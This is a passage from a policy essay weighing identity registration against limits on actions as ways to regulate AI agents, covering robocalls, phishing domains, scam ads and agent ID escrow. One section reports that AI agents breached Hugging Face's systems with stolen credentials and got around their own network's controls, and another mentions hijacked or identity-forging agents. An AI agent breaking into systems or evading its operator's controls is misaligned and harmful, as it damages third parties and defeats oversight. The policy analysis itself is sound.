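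Carriers can't enforce the consent rule in advance, because nothing in a call shows whether the recipient agreed to it. Recipients enforce the rule afterwards by suing for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke it knowingly. Calling 100 customers who had never agreed could cost the wholesaler $50,000. The risk of being sued deters a business with an address much more than a caller nobody can find.

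Customers can also withdraw their consent. A 2024 FCC rule would have let one opt-out stop all of a company's automated calls and texts, but the FCC kept postponing that part. According to *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026), since 25 November callers may apply an opt-out from one category of informational calls to that category alone. A café owner could stop the payment reminders and still hear about deliveries. Callers may also name a single way to opt out, so telling the agent to stop might not be enough. If the agent runs as twenty copies, they all need the same opt-out list.

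The Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC on 31 August to let political callers call mobiles with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without prior consent, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group's president argues in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that political speech deserves at least the freedom that the FCC already gives to calls about parcels and doctor's appointments. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicts a flood of robocalls and misinformation.

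The National Consumer Law Center also opposes the request in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

### Blocking by number and by pattern

Some calls are suspicious no matter who makes them. Carriers must block calls that display a number on a "do not originate" list, which contains numbers that never make outgoing calls, such as 911.

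Carriers may also block or label calls because of their pattern, though they have more discretion here. The i3forum, an industry group, suggests that they look at how long a customer's calls last, how many are very short and how many people answer. A scammer who phones strangers will have a lot of short calls and few answers. The wholesaler's agent might too, since people who owe money often don't pick up. If the agent makes 400 calls on Monday, the café might see "spam likely" when it calls on Tuesday.

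A good attestation could help the agent avoid that label, and the FCC asks whether it should bar carriers from blocking or labeling calls with an A-level attestation. Such a rule would help honest callers, but dishonest carriers already give A-level attestations freely, and the rule would make them more valuable to those carriers' customers.

The National Consumer Law Center thinks the FCC should put blocking first. It cites SK Teleco, a carrier whose scam calls investigators had repeatedly traced. The carriers receiving those calls knew about the tracebacks but kept accepting SK Teleco's traffic. The group infers that better identification won't help much if nobody acts on it. It wants rules that require every carrier along a call's route to know its traffic and "block calls of unknown legality".

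The SK Teleco example is persuasive, but applying that standard could block a very large number of legitimate calls. Carriers can't see whether the person being called has consented, so they can almost never tell whether an artificial-voice call is legal. If they had treated a missing signature as a reason to block, they would have blocked 45% of the calls in TransNexus's August data. Even blocking only calls with low grades could do harm. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C and that blocking them would effectively shut deaf callers out of the phone network. The FCC's existing rules make an exception for emergencies and almost never allow carriers to block a call to 911.

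Blocking a carrier's calls after repeated tracebacks lead to it seems more sensible than blocking every doubtful call. Regulators would use identity to find the carrier and then stop its calls, as the FCC did with the car-warranty scam.

### Singapore's register of text senders

STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover text messages. Singapore has tried a compulsory register of sender names for texts, with clearer results. Businesses there can send texts under a name instead of a number, and until recently anyone could use almost any name. In December 2021, scammers sent texts under the name of the bank OCBC, and phones displayed them in the same thread as the bank's real messages. About 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million.

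Singapore opened a register of sender names for text messages in March 2022, and since the end of January 2023 organisations have had to register any name they use. Phones show texts sent under unregistered names as coming from "Likely-SCAM". IMDA, the digital regulator, reported that scams by text message fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The government reported that cases fell 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory, compared with the three months before.

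The first figure overstates the effect, because the comparison begins with the quarter of the OCBC scam. In January 2022, Singapore's banks also removed links from texts to retail customers and introduced a delay of at least 12 hours before a new security token would work. These controls on actions rather than identity may explain part of the fall. The 70% figure is more convincing because no comparable event distorts its starting point, although three months is a short period.

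Singapore's police recorded 31,728 scams of all kinds in 2022 and 46,563 in 2023. Many of them came through messaging apps and social media, which the register didn't cover. The register seems to have protected text messages without reducing fraud overall.

Singapore's register of text-message sender names probably worked better than America's call signatures because texts from unregistered names get a warning label, whereas an unsigned American call usually still rings. Singapore can be strict because only organisations send texts under a name, and there aren't very many of them, while everybody makes phone calls. A register for AI agents would also need a rule for those that don't register, and a strict rule would be easier to justify for agents that contact thousands of strangers than for one that books its owner's appointments.

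### The invoice agent on the phone

American rules would treat the wholesaler's calls roughly as follows.

| What happens | Caller authentication | Consent and blocking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent phones customers who owe money | An A or a B, depending on who supplies the phone service | Legal with consent, but the pattern may earn a spam label |
| It phones 300 customers who have already paid | The same grade | No carrier can see the ledger, so the calls go through |
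| It phones a café at three in the morning | The same grade | Federal calling hours cover telemarketing and some debt collectors, but probably not a firm chasing its own business invoices |
| An outsider fakes the wholesaler's number | A careful carrier won't give an A, but a careless one may | Carriers may notice if there are many calls |
| A hijacker has the agent ask customers to pay into a new account | The same grade as on an honest day | The calls look normal, and the customers agreed to calls about invoices |

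Lawmakers could easily prevent automated calls at three in the morning by extending the limits on calling hours to all automated calls and having carriers enforce them. They would need to exempt emergencies and agree on how to determine the recipient's time zone, since people keep their mobile numbers when they move.

The hijacked agent is much harder to stop on the phone network. It calls from the right number, at a normal hour, about real invoices that the customers owe. A carrier would have to listen to the conversation to notice that the account number had changed. The café's bank has a better chance of catching the fraud, because it can see that the café has paid the wholesaler for years and is about to send $3,000 to an account the café has never paid before.

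## Evasion and enforcement compared

The café's bank is likely to catch that fraud only if the thief hasn't planned for it. A thief who has planned might ask for several smaller payments, describe them as something else, or persuade the café to pay in a way the bank can't see. These are the main ways around an action rule. People who want to avoid an identity rule have more options, because they can target the credential, the company behind it, the registry that issues it or the country whose law applies.

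### Getting around an identity rule

The easiest way to evade identity-based rules is to leave an agent unregistered and hope nobody notices it. A service could ask for proof of human identity before allowing risky actions, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on monitoring agents, warns that an agent might forge or steal identity documents.

Signed credentials make it harder to pose as someone else's agent. But according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), attackers can still steal a key, or use a valid one of their own and lie about what the agent is for. The paper predicts a result similar to that of email, where standards for verifying senders reduced some kinds of abuse but spam and phishing continued by other routes. Credentials would probably stop casual offenders and push determined ones towards more expensive methods.

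One way to evade identity-based regulation is to register through a front company. The registry then lists a real company and address, but not the person who gives the orders. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a related threat, in which one adversary runs a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. A registry that checks entries one at a time will approve them all. The paper also lists the threat of owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did.

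The registry may also prefer not to look closely at its customers. If several registries compete, one can win business by asking fewer questions than the rest, as some phone carriers do when they vouch for callers. If the operator is foreign, an American court may know exactly who owns the agent and still be unable to collect a fine.

### Agents without a provider

Identity rules are hardest to enforce against an agent that someone runs privately on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work so that anyone can download it and keep using it. There is no outside provider to register, no provider's log to search and no subscription to cancel. Developers could train their models to identify themselves, but users can undo such training. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of an open-weight OpenAI model from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

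*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests two ways to reach these agents. One is through computing power. A large group of agents needs a lot of it, and renting from a cloud company can be cheaper than buying machines. A cloud company that noticed a large deployment could ask the customer to prove that its agents carry identifiers. This wouldn't reach a single agent on a home computer.

The other way to enforce regulation is through the services that agents need. A bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a provider it trusts, much as Hadfield's off-switch would require. According to the paper, many people would probably accept this because the official interface is more convenient than having an agent imitate a person. That is probably true of the wholesaler, but a thief will put up with the inconvenience of having an agent imitate a person.

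Hadfield and colleagues also imagine AIs that have no human principal and run on poorly monitored computers. A register would have no responsible person to list for such an agent. If lawmakers expect private agents to become common, they have a strong reason to apply the basic limits on payments and calls whether or not an agent is registered.

### Getting around an action rule

The thief who sends forty refunds of $490 is splitting a theft to stay under a $500 limit. An abuser can split acts over time, between accounts or between gatekeepers. An abuser can also relabel an act without changing it, calling a refund a payment to a supplier or a sales call a customer survey. Lawmakers can broaden their definitions in response, but the broader definitions will also cover more honest payments and calls. Finally, an abuser can switch to a channel with no gatekeeper, for example by moving money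 into privately held cryptocurrency.

Action rules often limit the damage even when abusers evade them. Small payments take longer to add up, and the victim may not use the unguarded channel. Identity rules tend to fail completely once evaded, because a front company with a credential can have its agent do whatever an honest company's agent can do. Action rules lose this advantage when a single act is enough to cause the harm. For example, delaying an order for a dangerous DNA sequence doesn't help if the supplier still ships it.

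### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose an abuser gains g from each act and can perform L acts before someone stops the identity in use. Each identity costs c. The abuser also faces a penalty S with probability p, so the expected penalty is pS. Abuse pays as long as

gL > c + pS.

Action limits lower L. Identity rules raise c because a strict registry makes each identity harder to get. They also raise p because investigators are more likely to find the person behind each identity.

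Suppose a nuisance caller earns 1 cent a call and makes 10,000 calls before a carrier blocks the number, so each number brings in $100. If a new number costs more than $100, the caller loses money even if the police never catch anyone. If it costs less and there is no penalty, the caller can keep buying numbers at a profit.

Weak identities cost far less than $100. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to verify a fake online account by text message. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. These are prices for website accounts, not phone lines or agent IDs, and some of the accounts don't work. But if a caller's identity cost the same, it would pay for itself after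 26 calls at the American price and 493 at the Japanese price.

A regulator could block every number after 26 automated calls, but the wholesaler's agent couldn't get through its 2,000 invoices. If an identity cost $20, a limit of 2,000 calls would remove the nuisance caller's profit and still let the agent finish its week's invoices. A more expensive identity lets the regulator set looser limits for everyone. The cost also falls mainly on abusers, since the wholesaler needs only one identity, while the nuisance caller needs a new one after every block.

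Theft is much harder to deter with a fee. If a thief can take $10,000 before the bank stops the account, c + pS must exceed $10,000. No registry could charge honest firms a fee near that amount, so most of the deterrence has to come from the penalty. The table assumes an identity costs $10 and gives the penalty at which the abuser would break even.

| What the abuser does with one identity | Gain (gL) | Break-even penalty if p is 10% | Break-even penalty if p is 1% |
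|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 nuisance calls | $100 | $900 | $9,000 |
| 1,000 nuisance calls | $10 | None needed | None needed |
| Theft with a $10,000 limit | $10,000 | $99,900 | $999,000 |
| Theft with a $500 limit | $500 | $4,900 | $49,000 |

A fine of $999,000 does little to deter a thief who can't pay it. If the thief is beyond the reach of the courts, the chance of punishment, p, is close to zero, and no fine is large enough. Only the limit, L, is left to change, and cutting it from $10,000 to $500 deters theft more than any realistic registration fee.

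A stolen credential can be cheap, and it lowers p because the evidence points to the victim. A front company costs more to set up, but it also lowers p if the person in charge stays off the paperwork. The model works badly for people who aren't after money. Someone who wants to disrupt an election, for example, may be willing to lose $100 on every 10,000 calls.

### A test with domain names

Phishers, who set up fake websites to steal passwords, need a constant supply of new domain names, so their choices offer a partial test of the model. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) identified about 28,000 names that criminals had registered for phishing, then compared 1,066 combinations of a registrar (a firm that sells names) and an ending such as .com.

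Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domain registrations, while each dollar off the regular price was associated with only 6.6% more. Registrars that validated a buyer's phone number or email address before the sale had 70% fewer malicious registrations, and strict rules on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. In a second analysis, domains sold under such rules had about 19% lower odds of being malicious, which suggests that the rules deterred phishers more than they deterred honest buyers.

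The largest increase, 401%, was at registrars that let software open accounts or register names. AI agents may weaken the distinction between these registrars and others, since an agent can fill in a form designed for people.

Taking the malicious sites down faster made almost no difference. This fits poorly with the model, in which a faster takedown lowers L and should deter phishers. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that even a short-lived site brings in enough passwords and money to be worthwhile. If most of the gain comes in the first few hours, closing the site in two days instead of four hardly reduces it. Revoking an agent's registration has the same weakness, whereas a cap applies from the first refund.

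The percentages are correlations, which may not reflect cause and effect. Registrars that gave away free security certificates, for example, had 81% fewer malicious registrations, but it is hard to see why a free certificate would discourage a phisher. The study also compares registrars with one another, so a low count at a strict registrar may partly reflect phishers going elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier case in which spammers switched to other domain endings after the Chinese registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10.

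### Why a running total needs an identity

A bank can refuse a single $600 refund without knowing who asked for it, but to limit a day's refunds to $2,000, it has to know which requests came from the same source. In the model, each identity can perform at most L acts, so someone with N identities can perform N × L. If new identities are free, that person can get around any cumulative limit by creating more of them.

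American rules on reporting cash illustrate the problem. A bank must file a report when it knows that cash deposits totaling more than $10,000 in one business day were made by or on behalf of the same person. In an example from FinCEN, someone pays $5,000 into a personal account and later that day pays $6,000 into an employer's account. Neither deposit requires a report by itself, so the bank has to file one only if it knows that the same person made both.

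Another FinCEN document describes a customer who hands $7,000 to each of two outlets of a money transfer company, for the same recipient. Neither outlet knows about the other payment, so only the company above them can see that the total is $14,000. If the customer had used two unrelated companies, neither would have seen more than $7,000. The rule, in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, so it combines transactions across those branches but not across separate banks.

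Congress has also made splitting deposits to avoid a report illegal. *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo) bars anyone from causing a bank to miss a report for the purpose of evading the requirement. This raises S for people who split their deposits, but prosecutors still have to connect the deposits to one person and prove that the purpose was evasion.

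For a limit at one bank, an account number is enough identification, even without a name, provided the thief can't easily open more accounts. A limit across many firms needs either a shared identifier or a central body that can match the firms' records. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of the CFTC, which collects personal details from traders above a certain size so that it can add up their trading across accounts and brokers. Sarao's orders showed why a regulator might want to do that. A central body could do the same for agents' large payments and leave out small ones.

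### What gatekeepers gain and lose

Abuse often passes through a few firms. In Nosyk and colleagues' data, 20 of 157 registrars accounted for 83.8% of the malicious domain names, and the phone industry has found a similar concentration among carriers. A regulator can inspect 20 firms closely, but those firms may profit most from the abuse.

Meta is the best-documented example. According to a Reuters investigation of its internal documents on scam advertising (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff expected that checking every advertiser's identity would reduce scams. They estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law forced it to.

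The model applies to gatekeepers as well as abusers. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, documents show that Meta expected $1 billion in fines over scam ads and earned $3.5 billion from high-risk ads every six months. In early 2025, Meta's team for vetting questionable advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue.

Taiwan told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

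Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that over the past year, investment scams fell by 96% and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%. These figures measure different things, but a good part of the difference may be because Taiwan also checked the ads themselves, by scanning them with its own AI system and setting up a portal where citizens could report them.

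Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures. He also denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation.

### What a regulator can observe

Regulators can read every entry in a register, but they can't see who is missing from it. They can test a transaction limit more directly by opening an account, attempting a forbidden payment and checking whether the bank stops it. To find patterns across thousands of payments, they depend on the bank's records.

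Depending on the gatekeeper can go wrong, as it did in Japan. Officials there judged Meta's progress against scam ads by searching its public ad library. According to the documents, Meta's staff worked out which searches people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up. They soon reported several days with no scam ads in the results. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the verification rule Meta had feared.

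Stone says this is not misleading because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. Meta did remove the ads its staff found, but the searches no longer showed how common scams were in the rest of the system. A regulator that wants to know whether banks stop unregistered agents should therefore choose its own test payments and keep them secret. Researchers did something similar by setting up phone lines as bait for calls.

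### Across borders

When Taiwan's rule took effect, Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. According to internal documents, both the revenue and the harm had moved. The advertisers didn't have to do anything, because they had already chosen several markets and the software sent their ads wherever the rules allowed.

Sellers of fake accounts have adapted similarly. According to the University of Cambridge, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, but sellers inside Russia kept supplying accounts for other countries.

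Arbel and colleagues expect agents to need international rules for the same reason. A company run by AIs and registered in Delaware might do business in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. They suggest that countries recognise one another's registers, as they already do with ordinary companies, if the registers meet minimum standards. Honest firms would then not have to register everywhere. But the arrangement would also bring back the problem of lax registries, since an operator turned away by one country could register in the least demanding participating country. The minimum standards, and a willingness to expel countries that ignore them, would therefore matter more than the recognition.

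Arbel and colleagues also think that large jurisdictions could start alone and that others would have strong incentives to follow. That is plausible for agents whose operators want American or European customers, but the rules wouldn't reach a scammer whose victims, bank and computers are all elsewhere.

A rule about what an agent does depends less on where the agent runs than a rule about who it is. A wholesaler's bank in Ohio can hold a refund whether the instruction came from Ohio or overseas, without anyone being extradited. But once the money has left, a foreign bank may ignore a request to return it, so cross-border payments have to be checked before the transfer.

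### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and tracing them without IDs took more than a week. This was close to a best case for such tracing, because OpenAI came forward.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline. It knew that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the records had not revealed whose agents they were, which model they used, or even whether the model was open-weight or ran on a company's servers.

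In its later technical report, OpenAI explains how the two companies made the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again.

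Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. That was enough to link the two cases, nine days after the compromise began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed the link publicly the next day.

If each request had carried an ID that named OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion, which might have saved most of the nine days. But the agents got in partly by using Hugging Face customers' credentials, and they sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. An ID that OpenAI's network attached to approved traffic might have been missing from their requests, because the agents had found a way around the network's controls. Hugging Face could have required an agent ID with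 every upload, but the agents would have looked like ordinary customers.

Proof-of-possession credentials, which Otsuka and colleagues also describe, might have helped more. The agents found many of the credentials exposed on the public internet, and with proof-of-possession, a copy would have been useless without the customer's private key. Proof-of-possession wouldn't have fixed the security flaws that the agents also exploited.

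The companies succeeded because each had half of the evidence and they shared it, but other owners might not cooperate. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* treats denial by an agent's owner as a threat that an ID system should address, and a signed record would be good evidence against such an owner. But an owner who planned to deny everything would have the strongest reason to run the agent without an ID.

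## What each approach reveals about people

The records used to catch dishonest owners also cover every honest owner. Suppose the wholesaler's owner has a second agent at home, which orders groceries, phones the clinic and searches the web. If it shows the same ID everywhere, the shop, the phone company and the search engine each hold records of the owner's private life that can be matched by ID and combined into a profile. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that the traceability auditors need also makes such profiles possible.

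An action check doesn't need an ID, but it has to examine the action. A bank that enforces a $500 limit needs only the amount, which it already has. To catch forty small refunds, it needs the account's history. A phone carrier that listened to calls for signs of fraud would also overhear customers who never chose to deal with an agent.

| Rule | What it records | Who holds the record | Who can link it |
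|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of principals | Names and addresses | The register | Anyone |
| One agent ID for all services | The ID and each request | Every service the agent uses | Any services that compare records |
| A different ID for each service, with names in escrow | The same requests under separate IDs | The services, plus the registry or escrow holder | Mainly the registry or escrow holder |
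| Limit on a single payment | The amount | The bank | The bank, which already knows the customer |
| Running total or fraud pattern | Weeks or months of payments | The bank | The bank, and anyone it reports to |
| Check on what callers say | Both sides of the conversation | The carrier | The carrier, which knows both numbers |

Phone companies have lost records of both who their customers are and what they do. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, two American privacy groups, report in a joint filing to the FCC that a 2021 breach at T-Mobile exposed the Social Security and driving licence numbers of about 77 million people (CDT and EPIC, 2026). In 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had taken the call and text records of roughly 110 million customers from a cloud account protected only by a username and password. Call records alone can be dangerous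 enough that the FCC makes carriers leave calls to domestic violence hotlines off customers' bills.

Agents could also make people harder to track. *Private Again* (2026) describes an agent that browses, pays and leaves reviews without revealing whom it represents. A shop that never learns a customer's race can't charge them more because of it, although proving that a shop discriminates also becomes harder. A rule requiring every agent to tell the shop whom it represents would remove this protection.

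### What SIM registration achieved

Many governments already require people to show ID when they buy a prepaid SIM card, usually in the hope of reducing crime. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), a report by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found no empirical evidence of a direct reduction. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to a GSMA report quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, a policy assessment had found that registration didn't help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

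Operators have their own reasons to dislike registration, since they have to carry it out, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of effect. The Cambridge index of fake-account prices suggests that ID rules have some effect, because verifying a fake account costs far more in Japan than in Britain. The higher price probably hurts a spammer who needs thousands of numbers more than a kidnapper who needs only one and can pay someone else to buy it.

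SIM registration rules also create a trade in other people's identities. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns of an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards. Police who trace one of these cards find the wrong person.

Much of the burden of registration falls on people without documents. Privacy International points out that in some countries the poorest people often can't buy or register a SIM card because they have no ID, and that undocumented migrants can face the same problem. Where people bank by phone, those without a SIM card may lose access to banking too. An agent register would carry a similar risk if banks and public offices came to expect customers to use agents.

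### Prepaid phones and the FCC

The United States has no such rule for prepaid phones, but the FCC's questions this year about customers' names, addresses and ID numbers could lead to one. The FCC hasn't decided how to treat prepaid service, and asked whether the requirements should be different and whether prepaid customers can make illegal calls in bulk at all. The digital rights group EFF says the plan would end anonymous phone lines.

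CDT and EPIC object that more than seven million American citizens of voting age have no current government photo ID. The FCC also suggested asking for a second phone number, which someone buying their only phone doesn't have. It asked whether carriers should reject PO boxes and mail-forwarding addresses, because scammers use them to hide. People who have fled a violent partner also use them to hide, and some states give survivors a substitute address.

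The two groups also doubt that the checks would stop many scams. In the FCC's largest robocall case, the callers used shell companies and stolen identities to place more than five billion calls in three months, and they would probably have passed the checks. CDT and EPIC added, in an August letter with Access Now, the American Civil Liberties Union and others, that the FCC has consistently targeted internet phone companies and carriers in its enforcement, not people with prepaid phones. They would limit any new checks to likely robocallers, such as customers who buy numbers in bulk, and forbid carriers to sell the data or use it for anything except fraud prevention.

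This is a strong case against checking everyone, but a weaker one against checking a firm that makes 2,000 calls a week. For everyone else, a limit on calls could replace the ID check. An anonymous phone that can make 50 calls a day is enough for someone in hiding but not much use to a robocaller. The limit would work only if each extra phone cost more than its calls earned.

### The audit trail gives up names

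American stock market regulators have moved away from collecting personal data. The Consolidated Audit Trail used to hold investors' names, addresses and birth years alongside the codes that link each investor's orders. In February 2025, the SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) ended the requirement to report those personal details for people with a US tax number. The SEC reasoned that hackers had become more sophisticated, and that a criminal who knew someone's name, address and recent trades could impersonate them and get into their account. Regulators could still ask a broker for the name behind a code, though the SEC admitted that this would be slower and take manual work.

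In January 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) extended the change to companies and foreign investors and required the operators to delete the details they had already stored, but it left the codes that link orders in place.

Pseudonymous agent IDs involve much the same tradeoff, so the securities industry's objections are relevant to them. SIFMA, a trade association, pointed out that once a regulator knows who is behind a code, it can in theory follow that investor's trading forever, at every broker, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry.

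Another industry group, the Financial Information Forum, thought outsiders might be able to reverse part of the process. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so anyone who obtained the converted numbers brokers submit could run every possibility through the same formula and look for matches.

The operators replied that they keep the converted numbers in an isolated database that very few staff can access. They can't delete the numbers, because the system would then issue a returning customer a new code each time. The SEC accepted this. A group of exchanges went further and told the SEC that the final codes contain no personal information and so pose no privacy risk. But some risk remains, because a code stops being anonymous to anyone who learns whose it is. An agent registry could avoid the reversal problem by assigning random identifiers, but it would still need to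 keep and protect a table matching them to people.

### IDs as a means of control

Some critics of agent IDs fear governments more than hackers. If most people come to shop, phone and search through agents, a state that can read the agents' records will know what nearly everyone does. It may also learn what they want, because Chan and colleagues' design lets an ID include an agent's instructions, which can mention an illness or a planned divorce. Revocation adds to the fear, because officials who can switch off a scammer's agents can also use that power against a journalist.

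A register may later be used for purposes other than its original one. The FCC presented its phone proposal as a way to stop robocalls, but the filing also mentions investigations of "fraud, espionage, or influence operations", according to The Next Web's *An FCC plan could end the anonymous burner phone in the US*. One answer is to require IDs only from businesses and public bodies. That would exempt the owner's home agent and still cover the one that collects invoices, but a scammer would claim their agent was personal.

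Supporters of agent IDs reply that services need to see only a pseudonym, while an escrow holder keeps the name and releases it through a legal process. China has built a national system along these lines. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the company and public agencies behind it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. When they wrote, the system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

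A service run by the Ministry of Public Security first verifies a person's identity, partly through a face check. The ministry gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number but no name. The second agency links that number to the person's agents and issues each agent a credential. A shop can then confirm that the agent belongs to a verified person, but not who that person is. To trace an agent, the authorities get the reference number from the second agency and take it to the ministry, which looks up the name.

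### Who holds the key?

In China's system, two agencies each hold half of the key, but both belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge that the protection comes from law and procedure. No technical barrier stops officials from improperly compelling both agencies to trace a person, and the system doesn't notify that person. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace.

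A cryptographic threshold scheme could make abuse harder by splitting the key among several parties, so that nobody can recover a name until enough of them cooperate. The paper concedes this but predicts that the state would appoint the parties anyway. It concludes that escrow is defensible only where the courts credibly restrain the authorities. It leaves open whether China meets that condition, which is the question its critics most want answered.

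Registration is voluntary under current Chinese law, though services can require it. If enough services do, an owner who refuses will have an agent that can't do much.

The split works better against thieves. Someone who broke into only the ministry's database would get people's names but not their agents. The other database lists agents without names, but it would still reveal a good deal because it groups all of a person's agents under one reference number. A thief who stole both could match every name to its agents.

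The escrow does little to stop services from linking an agent's repeated calls. Each Chinese agent has one public identifier for every service, and services that accept its credential keep records of its calls. They can pool those records without asking either agency. The owner's home agent might never state a name, but it orders groceries to one address and books appointments for one family. Anyone who recognises the address can link the whole history to the owner.

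Giving the agent a different identifier at each service makes this harder but not impossible. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) argues that AI is now good enough at matching records to connect even service-specific identifiers to permanent ones. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can work out who someone is from supposedly anonymous traces. It notes that earlier privacy tests mostly looked at whether agents leaked or misused sensitive information.

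A sensible rule would require a lasting identifier only where someone needs it. A bank has to recognise a returning customer to enforce a daily limit, but a café taking one booking could accept an identifier that the agent never uses again.

Strict secrecy also makes it harder for victims to learn who is responsible. In the Chinese design, if an anonymous agent overcharges a café owner by $80, the owner can't find out whose agent it was without getting the authorities to start a trace, and few would do that for $80. The designers accept this because any tool that let victims identify principals would also be available to the companies that want to profile them.

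### Proving that you are human

Rules for AI agents also affect people who don't use agents, because a website that must treat agents differently will want everyone else to prove they are human. CAPTCHA puzzles no longer prove this. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in one of Google's common tests with no more attempts than a person needs. Websites could ask for identity documents instead, but these reveal too much. In American states that require age checks, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages, and it often collects a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

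*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to prove only that someone is a person. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that an applicant is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it, then issues one. When the holder visits a website, their device proves that it has a valid credential without showing which one. The site sees a pseudonym that works only there. It can't match it to the holder's pseudonyms at other sites, even with the issuer's help, but it can ban the holder and stop them from returning under a new name.

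The proposal calls for several issuers, so that no single body decides who counts as a person. Someone with credentials from five issuers might then get five accounts, which is a nuisance but far fewer than a bot network needs. The proposal would still leave out some of the roughly 850 million people who, Adler and colleagues note, have no official ID. They add that some credential holders may stop speaking freely because they don't trust the anonymity, even if the cryptography is sound.

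A holder can also use the credential to vouch for an agent, showing that a real person is behind it. If the agent misbehaves, a site can suspend that person's credential. Such a scheme could be voluntary in name only, since people may assume that an agent without a credential has something to hide. The café owner also can't use the credential to find out whom to sue.

Porcelli's design would build on the digital identity wallets that EU law requires member states to offer. A person shows their wallet to one issuer and receives a batch of tokens, which the issuer signs without seeing them. The browser uses up one token at each site. The site learns that a trusted issuer has checked a person, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell who is visiting. The network address can still reveal the visitor's identity, and firmly limiting how many identities each person can have depends on wallet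 features that don't exist yet.

People may also sell their proofs. Users of Idena, an earlier system that tested people at set times, rented their keys to others who ran many identities at once.

The tokens don't show that a human is at the keyboard, because Porcelli deliberately lets people hand them to programs, within the same quota. They wouldn't help a bank that had to turn away unregistered agents. A ticket seller could use them to limit each person to four seats, and it would hardly matter whether the fan or the fan's agent filled in the form.

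## Costs for developers, users and competition

Porcelli's tokens would cost a ticket buyer almost nothing, but registers, licences and payment checks are more expensive. Identity rules mostly create a fixed cost per agent, provider or firm, while action rules add a small cost to every act. Much of the cost of action rules falls first on the gatekeepers that run the checks.

### A hobbyist and a large firm

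Suppose a hobbyist builds an agent for a tennis club that makes 2,000 bookings and payments a year, while a large firm's agents make ten million. Under an identity rule, each registration costs $3,000 a year in fees, paperwork and a security review. Under an action rule, a gatekeeper spends 0.1 cents checking each act and holds one act in a thousand, and each hold takes $2 of somebody's time. The gatekeeper passes on the full cost, which averages 0.3 cents per act. These figures are invented, but the same method works with others.

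| | Hobbyist, 2,000 acts | Firm, 10 million acts, one registration | Firm, 10 million acts, 50 registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | $3,000 ($1.50 per act) | $3,000 (0.03 cents per act) | $150,000 (1.5 cents per act) |
| Action rule | $6 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

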